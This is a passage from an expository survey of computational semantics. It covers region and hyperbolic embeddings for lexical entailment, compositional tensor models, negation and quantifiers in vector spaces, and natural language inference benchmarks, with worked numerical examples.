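The whole "dog" box lies inside the "animal" box, so P(animal | dog) = 6/6 = 1, while P(dog | animal) = 6/40 = 0.15. "Dog" and "cat" do not overlap, so P(cat | dog) = 0. "Dog" and "pet" share an area of 3, which gives P(pet | dog) = 3/6 = 0.5 and P(dog | pet) = 3/9 = 0.33. An entity is a point, so Rex at (1.5, 2) is a dog and an animal but neither a cat nor a pet. With more dimensions, the same formula works with volumes in place of areas. These boxes represent extension, entailment, exclusion and the difference between "all" and "half", but they don't provide a way to find out where their edges belong.

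Boxes also cannot represent every logical combination of words. The intersection of two overlapping boxes is a box, but "dog or cat" and "not a dog" generally aren't boxes. Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2025), in *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, instead use linear subspaces, such as lines and planes through the origin. More general words get subspaces with more dimensions. "And" is the intersection of two subspaces, "not" is everything perpendicular to one, and "or" is everything that can be built by adding vectors from both. The results are also subspaces, but they don't behave quite like sets. If "dog" is the horizontal axis of a plane and "cat" is the vertical axis, "dog or cat" is the whole plane, including the diagonal, which is neither "dog" nor "cat".

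### What WordNet-trained spaces are given

Vendrov and colleagues trained their order embeddings on WordNet, without any text. Its hierarchy yields 838,073 pairs of a concept and a direct or indirect hypernym, and they held back 4,000 of these for testing. Most of the held-out pairs follow from the others by transitivity, so a program that only chained known pairs together was 88.2 per cent accurate. Order embeddings reached 90.6 per cent, and a version that used symmetric cosine similarity instead of the ordering reached 84.2 per cent. The ordering evidently helps, but the gain over chaining is 2.4 points. A word missing from WordNet also has no embedding.

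Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, changed the geometry of the space. In a tree where every node has several children, the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth, but the room in ordinary flat space grows much more slowly, so the lowest words become crowded. In hyperbolic space, room also grows exponentially. Nickel and Kiela place all words inside a ball of radius 1 and measure distance as

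d(**u**, **v**) = arcosh( 1 + 2|**u** − **v**|² / ((1 − |**u**|²)(1 − |**v**|²)) )

Distances grow rapidly towards the edge of the ball. Two points that each lie 0.9 from the centre, in directions at right angles, are separated by a hyperbolic distance of 5.2. The route through the centre is 5.9, only 13 per cent longer, whereas in flat space it would be 41 per cent longer than the direct one. This resembles a tree, where the path between two distant leaves runs through a common ancestor.

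Hyperbolic distance is symmetric, so it cannot give the direction of entailment. The direction comes from each word's distance to the centre, because general words end up near it. A hyperbolic space therefore tests entailment much as SLQS multiplied by cosine does, with one number for generality and another for relatedness. Hyperbolic vectors can also store a hierarchy in very few dimensions. In reconstructing WordNet's noun hierarchy, five-dimensional hyperbolic vectors scored a mean average precision of 0.82, against 0.17 for 200-dimensional Euclidean vectors. But reconstruction measures how well the vectors store a hierarchy they were trained on.

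### Regions learned from text

A space learned from text has to find the hierarchy for itself. Vilnis and McCallum (2014), in *Word Representations via Gaussian Embedding*, adapted skip-gram so that each word becomes a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a spread in every dimension. They test entailment with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is low if the second distribution covers the places where the first has most of its mass. In one dimension, with means μ and spreads σ, it is

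KL(*x* ‖ *y*) = ln(σᵧ/σₓ) + (σₓ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²) / (2σᵧ²) − ½

If "dog" and "animal" have the same mean and spreads of 1 and 3, the divergence is 0.65 from "dog" to "animal" and 2.90 from "animal" to "dog", so "a dog is an animal" correctly scores better than "an animal is a dog". But if "cat" also has a spread of 1 and its mean is 1 away from that of "dog", the divergence from "dog" to "cat" is 0.5, so "a dog is a cat" scores better than "a dog is an animal". The first term of the formula penalises "animal" for spreading its mass thinly, which is Emerson's density problem again. *Hierarchical Density Order Embeddings* (2018) proposes ignoring divergences below a threshold to reduce this problem.

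Vilnis and McCallum trained their model on about 3 billion words. On Baroni and colleagues' noun pairs, KL divergence had an average precision of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for the cosine between the means. The best F-score rose less, from 0.77 to 0.79. Relatedness alone can reject most of the false pairs in that dataset. Vilnis and McCallum acknowledge that people seldom say "look at that mammal", which had also been an obstacle for the inclusion hypothesis.

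The spread of a Gaussian is an unreliable sign of how general a word is, because ambiguous words also have large spreads. "Coldness" is a rare word with a large spread, which Vilnis and McCallum attribute to its several meanings. *Multimodal Word Distributions* (2017) gives each word a mixture of Gaussians, one for each sense, which raised both entailment scores by about two points over single Gaussians.

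Henderson and Popa (2016), in *A Vector Space for Distributional Semantics for Entailment*, found a way to use existing word2vec vectors. Each dimension represents a feature, and its value is the probability that the feature is known, as opposed to unknown. A word *y* entails *x* if everything known about an *x* is also known about a *y*. Treating the features as independent gives

P(*y* ⇒ *x*) ≈ product over features of (1 − (1 − *yₖ*) *xₖ*)

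Suppose the features are "is alive" and "barks", with values of (0.9, 0.9) for "dog" and (0.9, 0.1) for "animal". The probability that "dog" entails "animal" is 0.91 × 0.99 = 0.90, and the reverse is 0.91 × 0.19 = 0.17. If every value is exactly 0 or 1, the condition for entailment is the same as in order embeddings. A low value means that a feature is unknown rather than false, since the word "animal" leaves open whether the thing barks. A feature known to be false therefore needs a separate dimension.

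The dot product in word2vec treats two negative numbers as agreement, just like two positive ones. Henderson and Popa therefore read a large positive number as a feature known to be true, a large negative one as a feature known to be false, and a number near zero as unknown. They tested this on 1,643 pairs from BLESS. Half were hypernym pairs, and some of the others were hypernym pairs in reverse.

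| Accuracy (%) | Detecting hypernym pairs | Choosing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| dot product | 56.3 | 50.0 |
| known and unknown features | 64.5 | 68.8 |
| vector difference, after training | 64.3 | 72.3 |
| known and unknown features, after training | 80.1 | 90.0 |

The last two rows use a linear map from word2vec into a new space, learned from labelled pairs that shared no words with the test pairs. The vector difference did much worse, as expected of a method that cannot compare the two words. The result is good evidence that word2vec vectors contain some information about hypernymy that generalises to new words. Without labelled pairs, though, the method is still wrong about a third of the time.

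### Bass

Regions and hyperbolic distances both have trouble with words that have several unrelated hypernyms. Emerson's example is "bass", for which WordNet lists "singer", "voice", "melody", "pitch" and "instrument". If "bass" has one point and must be close to all of these, the triangle inequality forces them close to each other:

d(singer, instrument) ≤ d(singer, bass) + d(bass, instrument)

Representing an ambiguous word as a single box can imply something false. "Bass" can mean a singer or an instrument, so its box would lie inside both the "singer" and "instrument" boxes. Those two boxes would then overlap, implying that some singers are instruments.

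Giving each sense its own representation avoids the problem. This is easy for spaces trained on WordNet, because WordNet's entries are senses rather than strings of letters. A program that learns from text has to find the senses first, and Emerson doubts that a fixed list exists, since lexicographers disagree about how to divide a word's uses. Emerson prefers a region or classifier flexible enough to cover separate parts of the space without having to decide how many senses a word has.

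### Scores on HyperLex

For *HyperLex*, Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) asked people to rate 2,616 word pairs for how far the first word is a type of the second. At least ten people rated each pair, and the published scores run from 0 to 10. "Girl" and "person" scored 9.85, "guest" and "person" 7.22, and "person" and "guest" 2.88. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the human ratings.

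| Method | Trained on | Pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians | text | all | 0.21 |
| hyperbolic vectors | text | all | 0.26 |
| word frequency alone | text | all | 0.28 |
| order embeddings | WordNet | all | 0.19 |
| hyperbolic vectors | WordNet | nouns | 0.51 |
| subspaces | WordNet | nouns | 0.68 |
| agreement between people | – | all | 0.85 |

The two rows for hyperbolic vectors are the most informative because they share a geometry but get the hierarchy from different sources. *Embedding Text in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2018) trained one set on a small sample of Wikipedia. These vectors beat skip-gram vectors trained on the same sample, which scored 0.14 at best, but did slightly worse than counting how often the words occur. Nickel and Kiela trained the other set on WordNet. Their flat vectors, trained the same way, scored 0.39, well above the hyperbolic vectors trained on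 text. Hyperbolic geometry helps, but WordNet accounts for more of the difference. *Poincaré GloVe* (2018) also learns hyperbolic vectors from text, by adapting GloVe.

A model trained on WordNet can still score poorly on HyperLex. Vulić and colleagues note that order embeddings learned to make yes-or-no decisions, whereas HyperLex ratings are a matter of degree. The ratings also mix two kinds of degree, how typical X is of Y and how clearly X belongs to Y at all. Every human guest is a person, so a box for "guest" in that sense should lie wholly inside the box for "person", yet raters gave the pair 7.22. A space that represented every logical entailment correctly would therefore still not match the ratings exactly.

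A system can also learn from the ratings. In *Scoring Lexical Entailment with a Supervised Directional Similarity Network*, Rei, Gerz and Vulić (2018) trained a neural network on skip-gram vectors and part of HyperLex. Its scores had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings on the remaining pairs, but only 0.48 when the test pairs shared no words with the training pairs. Adding corpus statistics and examples from WordNet and a paraphrase database raised these figures to 0.69 and 0.54. Even then, the network gave "kid" and "parent" a score of 8.00, while people had given them 0.52, probably because the two words occur in similar contexts.

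### The lattice hypothesis

Large language models learn from far more text than earlier methods, so their vectors might contain a hierarchy that those methods missed. Kiho Park and colleagues argued in 2025 that such models represent categories as polytopes (regions with flat sides) and that levels of a hierarchy correspond to perpendicular directions. Xiong instead builds regions out of attributes in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (March 2026).

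Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction **d** and a threshold τ, and an object with vector **v** has the attribute if **v** · **d** ≥ τ. The vectors that meet this condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The test is a linear readout with a cutoff, so it does not have to satisfy Quigley's condition for exactness. A concept is the intersection of the half-spaces for its attributes. If "bird" requires having feathers and laying eggs, and "eagle" requires both of these and hunting, the region for "eagle" lies inside the one for "bird".

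In Formal Concept Analysis, a branch of mathematics, concepts defined in this way form a lattice, which means that any two concepts have a most specific concept that includes both and a most general concept included in both. Xiong proves this for the half-spaces, but the proof works for any table of objects and attributes, even one built from random vectors. Only the experiments can therefore show whether a language model's lattice resembles the real hierarchy.

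Real vectors do not fall neatly on either side of a boundary, so Xiong uses a graded test. The profile π of a concept lists how far its vector points in each attribute's direction, scaled so that the whole list has length 1. The score for "A is a kind of B" is

Inclusion(A ⊑ B) = Σ φ(π_B(*m*)) σ(π_A(*m*)) / Σ φ(π_B(*m*))

where both sums run over the attributes *m*. The function φ(*x*) = ln(1 + e^*x*) gives more weight to attributes that are strong in B, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) measures how far A has them. With the attributes "is alive" and "barks", let "dog" be (0.71, 0.71) and "animal" (0.8, −0.6). The score is 0.67 for "a dog is an animal" and 0.52 for the reverse. The score can never exceed 0.73, even for a concept and itself, because no entry in a profile exceeds 1. It therefore needs a cutoff, and unlike the box ratio it has no value that means "all".

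Xiong tested three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five parts of WordNet, which ranged from about 1,000 events to 7,700 plants. Each object's vector was the average of the model's last-layer vectors for its name and synonyms. The table gives F-scores for Llama 3.1 alongside those of a simpler baseline that uses averages of the vectors.

| Domain | Attributes, baseline | Attributes, half-spaces | Hypernyms, baseline | Hypernyms, half-spaces |
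|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| plants | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| food | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| events | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| cognition | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The half-spaces beat the baseline in every case here and in every case but one for the other two models. The exception was Mistral on the hypernyms of plants, where the half-spaces scored 0.57 and the baseline 0.61.

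WordNet does not list attributes, so Xiong used another language model, GPT-4o, to generate them and label which objects have them. The attribute scores therefore measure how well Llama's vectors agree with GPT-4o, and a mistake that both models learned from similar texts counts as a success. The hypernym scores are better evidence because the correct answers come from WordNet. But the directions still come from GPT-4o's labels, and one could look for hypernyms in those labels directly, by checking whether each attribute of "animal" also appears for "dog". Xiong's baselines do not include this check, so it is unclear how much of the hierarchy comes from the geometry of Llama's vectors rather than the labels.

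Xiong also looked for concepts that lie below two others at once. For "horse" and "zebra", the highest-ranked words included "pony", "stallion" and "foal", and for "eagle" and "falcon" they included "hawk" and "osprey". Xiong counts these as meaningful refinements, but they are wrong as intersections, since no pony is a zebra and no osprey is a falcon. They are words similar to both, which a search by cosine similarity would also return.

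## Composing sentence meanings: grammar, negation and quantifiers

Only sentences are true or false, so even a perfect vector for "dog" has to be combined with other vectors to represent something that can be true or false. Most sentences occur once or never in a corpus, so a program can't build their vectors by counting contexts and has to compute them from the vectors of their words.

The obvious way is to add them. With invented vectors of two numbers, let "dog" be (4, 1), "bites" (2, 2) and "man" (1, 3). Then

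dog + bites + man = (7, 6) = man + bites + dog

and "dog bites man" has the same vector as "man bites dog". Multiplying the vectors entry by entry gives (8, 6), again in either order. Baroni, Bernardi and Zamparelli (2014), in *Frege in Space*, make this point about "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs", and add that weights can partly fix it. If the subject counts double, "dog bites man" becomes (11, 7) and "man bites dog" becomes (8, 9).

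Weights distinguish the two sentences, but a linear formula over the weighted sums still can't always separate true sentences from false ones, just as the linear classifiers couldn't reject all mismatched word pairs. If Rex bit Ada, Bella bit Ben and nobody else bit anyone, any cutoff that accepts both true sentences also accepts at least one of the false sentences "Rex bit Ben" and "Bella bit Ada".

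Simple ways of combining word vectors still do well on some tests. Baroni and colleagues cite work by Jeff Mitchell and Mirella Lapata in which multiplication and weighted addition predicted people's similarity judgements about two-word phrases quite well. In 2012 such methods came close to the best systems at recognising paraphrases of whole sentences. But some of the successful versions ignored words like "not" and "some", and Baroni and colleagues suspect that the test sentences seldom depended on grammar.

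The meaning of many phrases is not a mixture of the meanings of their words. "Old cat" may combine the features of old things with those of cats, but there are no "some" things whose features could go into "some cat". A former owner is not a mixture of former things and owners. "Lice on dogs" and "lice and dogs" differ by one word, and addition treats that word as another vector to add, although it changes how the other two words relate.

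### Words as functions

*Frege in Space* takes its alternative from formal semantics. It treats nouns and sentences as vectors, and adjectives, verbs, determiners and prepositions as functions that turn vectors into other vectors. Adjectives show why this is attractive. What "brown" requires depends on the noun, so it is easier to describe as an operation on nouns than as a list of features. The philosopher Ran Lahav observed that a brown cow needs a brown coat but not brown eyes, whereas a brown crystal must be brown all the way through. A brown book can have white pages, but a brown newspaper can't.

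The simplest functions on vectors are linear maps, in which every number of the output is a weighted sum of the input numbers. A table of the weights is a matrix. Suppose that the contexts are "run" and "sleep", that "dog" is (4, 2), and that "old" is the matrix

| | from "run" | from "sleep" |
|---|---|---|
| to "run" | 0.5 | 0 |
| to "sleep" | 0.5 | 1 |

Then "old dog" has the value 0.5 × 4 + 0 × 2 = 2 for "run" and 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 4 for "sleep". The adjective has moved half of the noun's "run" value to "sleep".

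Baroni and Zamparelli showed in 2010 how to learn such a matrix. Their method counts the contexts of phrases that do occur, such as "old dog" and "old cat", and uses linear regression to find the matrix that best turns the noun vectors into the phrase vectors. The matrix can then produce a phrase vector for a noun that never occurred with "old". *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014) describes the same procedure for "run", with subjects in place of nouns. *Multi-Step Regression Learning for Compositional Distributional Semantics*, by Grefenstette, Dinu and colleagues, extends it to words that take several arguments. The extended method outperformed the leading methods of the time on two benchmarks.

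A transitive verb takes two arguments, so it needs a third-order tensor, a block of numbers with three indices: one for the subject, one for the object and one for the resulting sentence. With 300 dimensions for each, the tensor for a single transitive verb contains 27 million numbers. A verb like "give", which takes three arguments, needs a fourth-order tensor, and *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* puts its size at about 65 gigabytes.

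Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark (2010), in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, worked out how grammar can determine which argument goes where. Their framework later became known as DisCoCat, short for "categorical compositional distributional". Every word has a grammatical type. A noun has type *n*, a sentence has type *s*, and a transitive verb has type *n*ʳ *s* *n*ˡ, which means that it needs a noun on each side to form a sentence. In "John likes Mary" the types are

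*n* (*n*ʳ *s* *n*ˡ) *n* → *s*

Each *n* cancels against the neighbouring *n*ʳ or *n*ˡ, leaving only *s*. Each cancellation corresponds to feeding a noun's vector into the matching side of the verb's tensor. All sentences end up in the same space, whatever their length or structure, so any two can be compared. In some earlier tensor methods, sentences with different structures ended up in different spaces.

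Here is the calculation for a domain that contains only Rex and a man called Ben. Let Rex be (1, 0) and Ben (0, 1), and write truth as (1, 0) and falsity as (0, 1), as in the earlier work on exact readouts. If Rex bites Ben and there is no other biting, the tensor **B** for "bites" is:

| | object: Rex | object: Ben |
|---|---|---|
| subject: Rex | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| subject: Ben | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

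The sentence vector adds up all four cells, each weighted by the subject's number for its row and the object's number for its column:

sentence = Σᵢ Σⱼ subjectᵢ × objectⱼ × **B**ᵢⱼ

For "Rex bites Ben", only the top right cell has a nonzero weight, so the result is (1, 0), or true. For "Ben bites Rex", only the bottom left cell does, so the result is (0, 1), or false.

The same formula also works with vectors that have fractional values. If the two dimensions stand for pets and people, "dog" might be (0.9, 0.1) and "man" (0.2, 0.8). "Dog bites man" then gives the top right cell a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the result is (0.72, 0.28). "Man bites dog" gives it 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the result is (0.02, 0.98). Word order now matters, and the more usual event gets the higher score. The score measures how well "dog" and "man" fit a pattern in the tensor. It isn't a truth value for any particular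 dog and man, since it would be the same if no dog had bitten anyone for a year.

The exact truth values in the first calculation came from a table that already recorded who bites whom. In their own example, Coecke and colleagues give every man and woman a separate dimension. They describe this as far too simple for practical purposes, and they leave obtaining the tensors from data to later work.

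In *Formalizing Formal Semantics*, Chatzikyriakidis and Talman (2026) describe a fragment of DisCoCat formalized in the proof assistant Rocq, with a computer-checked proof that equivalent grammatical derivations give the same sentence meaning. They note that the formalization does not determine the word vectors or let anyone infer entailment from similarity.

### Negation and conjunction as matrices

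Once sentences have truth vectors, some of logic becomes ordinary matrix arithmetic. Coecke and colleagues represent "not" by the matrix that swaps the two numbers of a truth vector, so (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and the reverse. For "and", first multiply each number of one truth vector by each number of the other. From (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) this gives (*ac*, *ad*, *bc*, *bd*), to which one applies the matrix

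| | *ac* | *ad* | *bc* | *bd* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| false | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The result is (*ac*, *ad* + *bc* + *bd*), which is (1, 0) if both sentences are true and (0, 1) if either is false. *Towards a Formal Distributional Semantics* (Grefenstette, 2013) gives similar tensors for "or" and "if", and combines them with predicates and relations to simulate all of predicate logic except the quantifiers.

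Grefenstette also points out that the connectives can be applied to probabilities. If the two numbers in each input add up to 1, so do the two in the output. But the connectives multiply these numbers, so the results are correct only if the two sentences are independent. If "Rex is asleep" is (0.7, 0.3), then "Rex is asleep and Rex is asleep" gets a probability of 0.49 instead of 0.7, and "Rex is asleep and Rex is not asleep" gets 0.21 instead of 0. A contradiction gets a probability of 0 only when the inputs are exactly true or false. The graded truth vectors that a corpus might supply therefore break the logical laws that made the matrices useful.

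Grefenstette does not try to solve the separate problem of getting exact inputs. He concedes that the vectors in most systems do not cleanly represent entities, and suggests that similar vectors, such as those of "car" and "automobile", could indicate that two words apply to the same things. That would work for synonyms but not for antonyms such as "expensive" and "inexpensive", which also have similar vectors but never apply to the same things.

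### Why "every" and "some" are not linear

Interpreting a quantifier takes more than a truth value for each entity in turn. To decide whether everything is asleep, one has to know the whole set of sleepers. In a domain that contains only Rex and Tibby, each set can be represented by a pair of numbers, with a 1 for each member and a 0 for each non-member.

| Asleep | Vector | Everything is asleep | Something is asleep |
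|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Rex | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Tibby | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| both | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

A linear formula with a constant added has the form *f*(*x*, *y*) = *ax* + *by* + *c*. Whatever *a*, *b* and *c* are,

*f*(1, 1) + *f*(0, 0) = *a* + *b* + 2*c* = *f*(1, 0) + *f*(0, 1)

For "everything", the left side should be 1 + 0 and the right side 0 + 0. For "something", the left side should be 1 + 0 and the right side 1 + 1. Neither equation holds, so no such formula can compute either quantifier.

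Grefenstette was the first to prove that quantifiers are not linear in this kind of system, using a different argument. The vector of an empty set is all zeros, so doubling it changes nothing. But a linear map must double its output when its input doubles, and twice "false" is (0, 2), which isn't a truth value. This argument doesn't rule out a formula with an added constant, which need not double its output.

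Quigley (2026), in *A Vector Logic for Intensional Formal Semantics*, identifies exactly which functions of a set are linear once a constant is allowed. On a finite domain there are only three kinds: those that always give the same answer, those that check whether one particular entity is in the set ("Rex is asleep"), and those that check whether it is not ("Rex is not asleep").

To prove this for a finite domain, let *c* be the constant, and let each entity have a weight that the formula adds when the entity is in the set. The value for the empty set is *c*, so *c* is 0 or 1. If *c* is 0, each weight is the value for a set with one member, so each weight is also 0 or 1. The weights sum to the value for the whole domain, which is at most 1, so at most one entity has a weight of 1. The formula therefore does no more than check whether that entity is in the set. If *c* is 1, the same reasoning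 applies to 1 − *f*.

It follows that "every dog", "some dog", "no dog" and "most dogs" are not linear when there are two or more dogs, and that "at least three dogs" and "exactly three dogs" are not linear when there are three or more. If Rex is the only dog, "every dog is asleep" amounts to "Rex is asleep", which is linear.

The result depends on building a set's vector from its members. If every possible set had its own dimension, "every" would be linear, because one could give each set the right answer as its weight. Quigley proves that this always works, but the number of dimensions doubles with each added entity, from four for two entities to 1,048,576 for 20. Giving each set its own dimension also removes the reason for using vectors, since we could not infer anything about one set from the answer for a similar one.

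The same limit applies to words that quantify over situations. In formal semantics, "Rex must be asleep" is true if Rex is asleep in every situation compatible with certain information or rules. "Ada believes that Rex is asleep" is true if he is asleep in every situation compatible with Ada's beliefs. Quigley shows that such operators are linear only if there is at most one situation to check, apart from some special cases with infinitely many. "At the next moment" meets this condition because it refers to one time, but "always" does not, and neither does "believes" when the believer is unsure about something.

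### Counting first and deciding afterwards

Computing the quantifiers takes only one extra step. In the four-animal model, the set of dogs and the set of sleepers are both (1, 1, 0, 0). Their dot product is 2, the number of sleeping dogs. "Every dog is asleep" is true if this count equals the number of dogs, as it does here. If Bella wakes up, the count falls to 1 and "every dog is asleep" becomes false, but "a dog is asleep" stays true because it only requires a count above 0.

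Quigley calls this a linear accumulation followed by a decision. It also covers "most", which compares the number of sleeping dogs with the number of waking ones. With probabilities in place of counts, it covers "probably", if we take "probably" to mean that the probability is above one half. On this view, "probably *A*" and "probably *B*" do not together entail "probably *A* and *B*", although the same inference with "must" is valid. Suppose there are three equally likely situations, and that Rex is asleep in the first two and Tibby in the last two. Each is probably asleep, with a probability of two thirds, but the probability that both are asleep is only one third.

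A single unit of the simplest kind of neural network computes a weighted sum and then applies a cutoff. On the domain of Rex and Tibby, a unit with a cutoff of 1.5 computes "everything" and one with a cutoff of 0.5 computes "something". "Exactly one thing" needs two cutoffs, because the count must be above 0.5 and below 1.5, so a small network can compute it but a single unit can't. The theorem therefore rules out a type of formula, but it doesn't rule out networks with nonlinear steps.

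Such networks do learn quantifiers in practice. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reviews experiments in which neural networks received a representation of a situation and a label for an unknown quantifier, and had to learn whether the quantifier was true of the situation. The networks, which were tested on new situations, learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" with less training than the unnatural "at least 6 or at most 2". The first two quantifiers are monotone, which means that enlarging the set in question can change the answer in only one direction. How easily networks learned different quantifiers was much the same for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, as for an older type.

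Unlike word vectors, these networks received the situation as input and were trained on the correct answers. A dot product can count sleeping dogs only if each dimension stands for an individual, but the dimensions of a word vector stand for contexts such as "vet" and "tail". The dot product of the vectors for "dog" and "asleep" therefore measures how much their contexts overlap, and no cutoff on that number will show how many dogs are asleep.

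### Function words in a corpus

The high frequency of "not", "every" and "some" is part of what makes their meanings hard to learn from a corpus. In the table of counts at the start, "the" has a PPMI of 0 with all four nouns, so a vector for "the" with those nouns as contexts would contain only zeros. A word that is equally likely to appear with any topic has no characteristic contexts, and adding its vector to another changes nothing. If "not" behaved in the same way, the additive vector of "not asleep" would be the vector of "asleep".

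Real function words are not spread quite so evenly across contexts. *Frege in Space* grants that vectors from narrow context windows may contain useful information about them, but expects this information to concern grammar more than meaning. For instance, "some" and "every" both occur before singular nouns, but this reveals little about how many things each requires. Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues (2017), in *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives*, likewise found virtually no evidence that distributional vectors capture the meaning of grammatical words. The classifier that compared phrases such as "all dogs" and "some dogs" did better than guessing, but it used vectors built from the contexts of whole phrases and may have relied on a shortcut.

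Counting contexts for negated phrases doesn't solve the problem either. "A dog was barking" and "No dog was barking" have opposite truth values, but the words around "a dog" and "no dog" are the same. People mostly deny things that someone might otherwise have believed, so words like "kennel", "lead" and "vet" appear in both denials and assertions about dogs.

One response is to define negation by hand. The swap matrix works on a truth vector because swapping its two numbers exchanges true and false. A vector of contexts has no such pair, and as Kruszewski and colleagues argue, there is no reason to expect that swapping its entries would produce the meaning of a negated word. Dominic Widdows proposed in 2003 that "*a* not *b*" should be the part of *a* that is perpendicular to *b*:

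**a** NOT **b** = **a** − ((**a** · **b**) / |**b**|²) **b**

This operation was designed for searches such as "web NOT internet", where the user wants to exclude a whole topic. It removes too much when used to describe things. With dog = (0, 4, 3, 0) and cat = (0, 3, 4, 0), "dog NOT cat" is (0, 1.12, −0.84, 0). The entry for "tail" has become negative, even though a dog that isn't a cat still has a tail. Kruszewski and colleagues give the example "Italian but not Roman", which describes someone who shares much with Romans, including their language.

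Karl Moritz Hermann, Edward Grefenstette and Phil Blunsom suggested in 2013 that vectors should store a word's domain separately from its value, and that negation should change only the value. "Not blue" would then still describe a colour. This fits how people use the phrase, but Kruszewski and colleagues could not see how to obtain separate domain and value features from a corpus on a large scale.

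### What a thing might be if it is not a dog

In logic, "not a dog" applies equally to everything outside the set of dogs, including wolves and screwdrivers. In conversation, "This is not a dog, it is a wolf" sounds natural, while "This is not a dog, it is a screwdriver" needs a very strange situation, even though both sentences are grammatical and could be true. *Composing Conversational Negation* (2021) makes the same contrast between a hamster that turns out to be a guinea pig and one that turns out to be a planet.

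Kruszewski and colleagues attribute this to how people usually use negation. Speakers deny that something is a dog when a listener might have taken it for one, so the denial suggests alternatives that are easy to confuse with dogs. They asked people to rate how plausible various alternatives were, then tried to predict the ratings from word vectors. Similarity between the negated noun and the alternative predicted the ratings almost as well as they thought possible, and training a model specifically on negation helped only slightly. People also prefer close alternatives more strongly when completing negated sentences than affirmative ones, so the preference is not just a general tendency to mention similar things together.

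Word vectors succeed here because of the same property that made them look so bad at logic. The words that can replace "dog" after a denial are much the same as those that share its contexts. But this success is limited to predicting what a speaker is likely to mean, and doesn't extend to what the sentence rules out. Similarity should also rank "spaniel" and "puppy" highly as alternatives to "dog", although "This is not a dog, it is a spaniel" is a contradiction. Excluding them while keeping "wolf" requires the information that spaniels are dogs and wolves are not, but cosine similarity does not distinguish a hyponym from a co-hyponym.

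The alternatives also depend on the rest of the sentence. Kruszewski and colleagues discuss "Johnny didn't travel to Manchester by train", an example from earlier psychological research. Stressing "train" suggests that he took a car or a bus, stressing "Manchester" suggests that he went to another city, and stressing "Johnny" suggests that somebody else made the trip. No fixed vector for "not" can represent all of these. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore propose treating negation as a function that takes the negated word and returns a probability for each word that might come next, so that negation is a prediction about the conversation rather than part of the sentence's vector.

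## What entailment benchmarks for sentences have shown

Natural language inference tests whether a system can tell which sentences follow from which, however it handles words like "not" and "every". The system receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which counts as neutral. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez, 2025) gives the premise "A dog jumping with a ball in its mouth", which entails "An animal with a ball" but not "A cat with a ball". A system therefore needs to know that dogs are animals and not cats, and it also has to relate the rest of the premise to the rest of the hypothesis.

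### Five datasets

The table gives one item from each of the main English datasets. The RTE premise is shortened.

| Dataset | Size | Premise | Hypothesis | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FraCaS (1996) | 346 | An Irishman won the Nobel prize for literature. | An Irishman won a Nobel prize. | yes |
| RTE-3 (2007) | 1,600 | Edison, Dickson and the other employees of Edison's laboratory made progress. | Dickson worked for Edison. | entailment |
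| SICK (2014) | about 10,000 | Two teams are competing in a football match. | Two groups of people are playing football. | entailment |
| SNLI (2015) | 570,000 | A soccer game with multiple males playing. | Some men are playing a sport. | entailment |
| MultiNLI (2018) | 433,000 | Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. | contradiction |

Semanticists wrote the FraCaS problem set between December 1993 and January 1996. According to *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), they meant it to test semantic theories as well as computer systems. Each problem has one to five premises and a question to answer with "yes", "no" or "don't know" (AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi, 2025). The problems cover standard topics of formal semantics, such as quantifiers, negation, comparatives and ellipsis. Bill MacCartney and Christopher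 Manning later turned the questions into statements.

Ido Dagan and colleagues started the Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges in 2005 for practical applications such as question answering. At first, systems only had to determine whether a hypothesis followed from a text. The 2008 challenge introduced a three-way choice between entailment, contradiction and unknown.

Marco Marelli and colleagues designed SICK for systems that compose word vectors into sentence vectors. It consists of pairs of short descriptions of photographs and videos. *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing* (2025) explains that people rated each pair for relatedness from 1 to 5 and chose one of the three entailment labels for it.

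SNLI and MultiNLI are large enough to train neural networks on. For SNLI, Samuel Bowman and colleagues showed crowdworkers a photograph's caption but not the photograph. Each worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MultiNLI used much the same method with premises from ten kinds of English, including fiction, government documents and telephone conversations.

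### What a reader would infer

A logician would reject some of the official answers. For example, the males in the SNLI item could all be boys, in which case no men are playing. The RTE organisers deliberately chose a looser standard, under which a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Bizzoni and Dobnik, in *Distributional semantic models for detection of textual entailment*, contrast this with the strict logical definition behind FraCaS. Their example of an inference that needs outside knowledge is from "John lives in Paris" to "John lives in France". Readers accept it without hesitation because they already know that Paris is in France.

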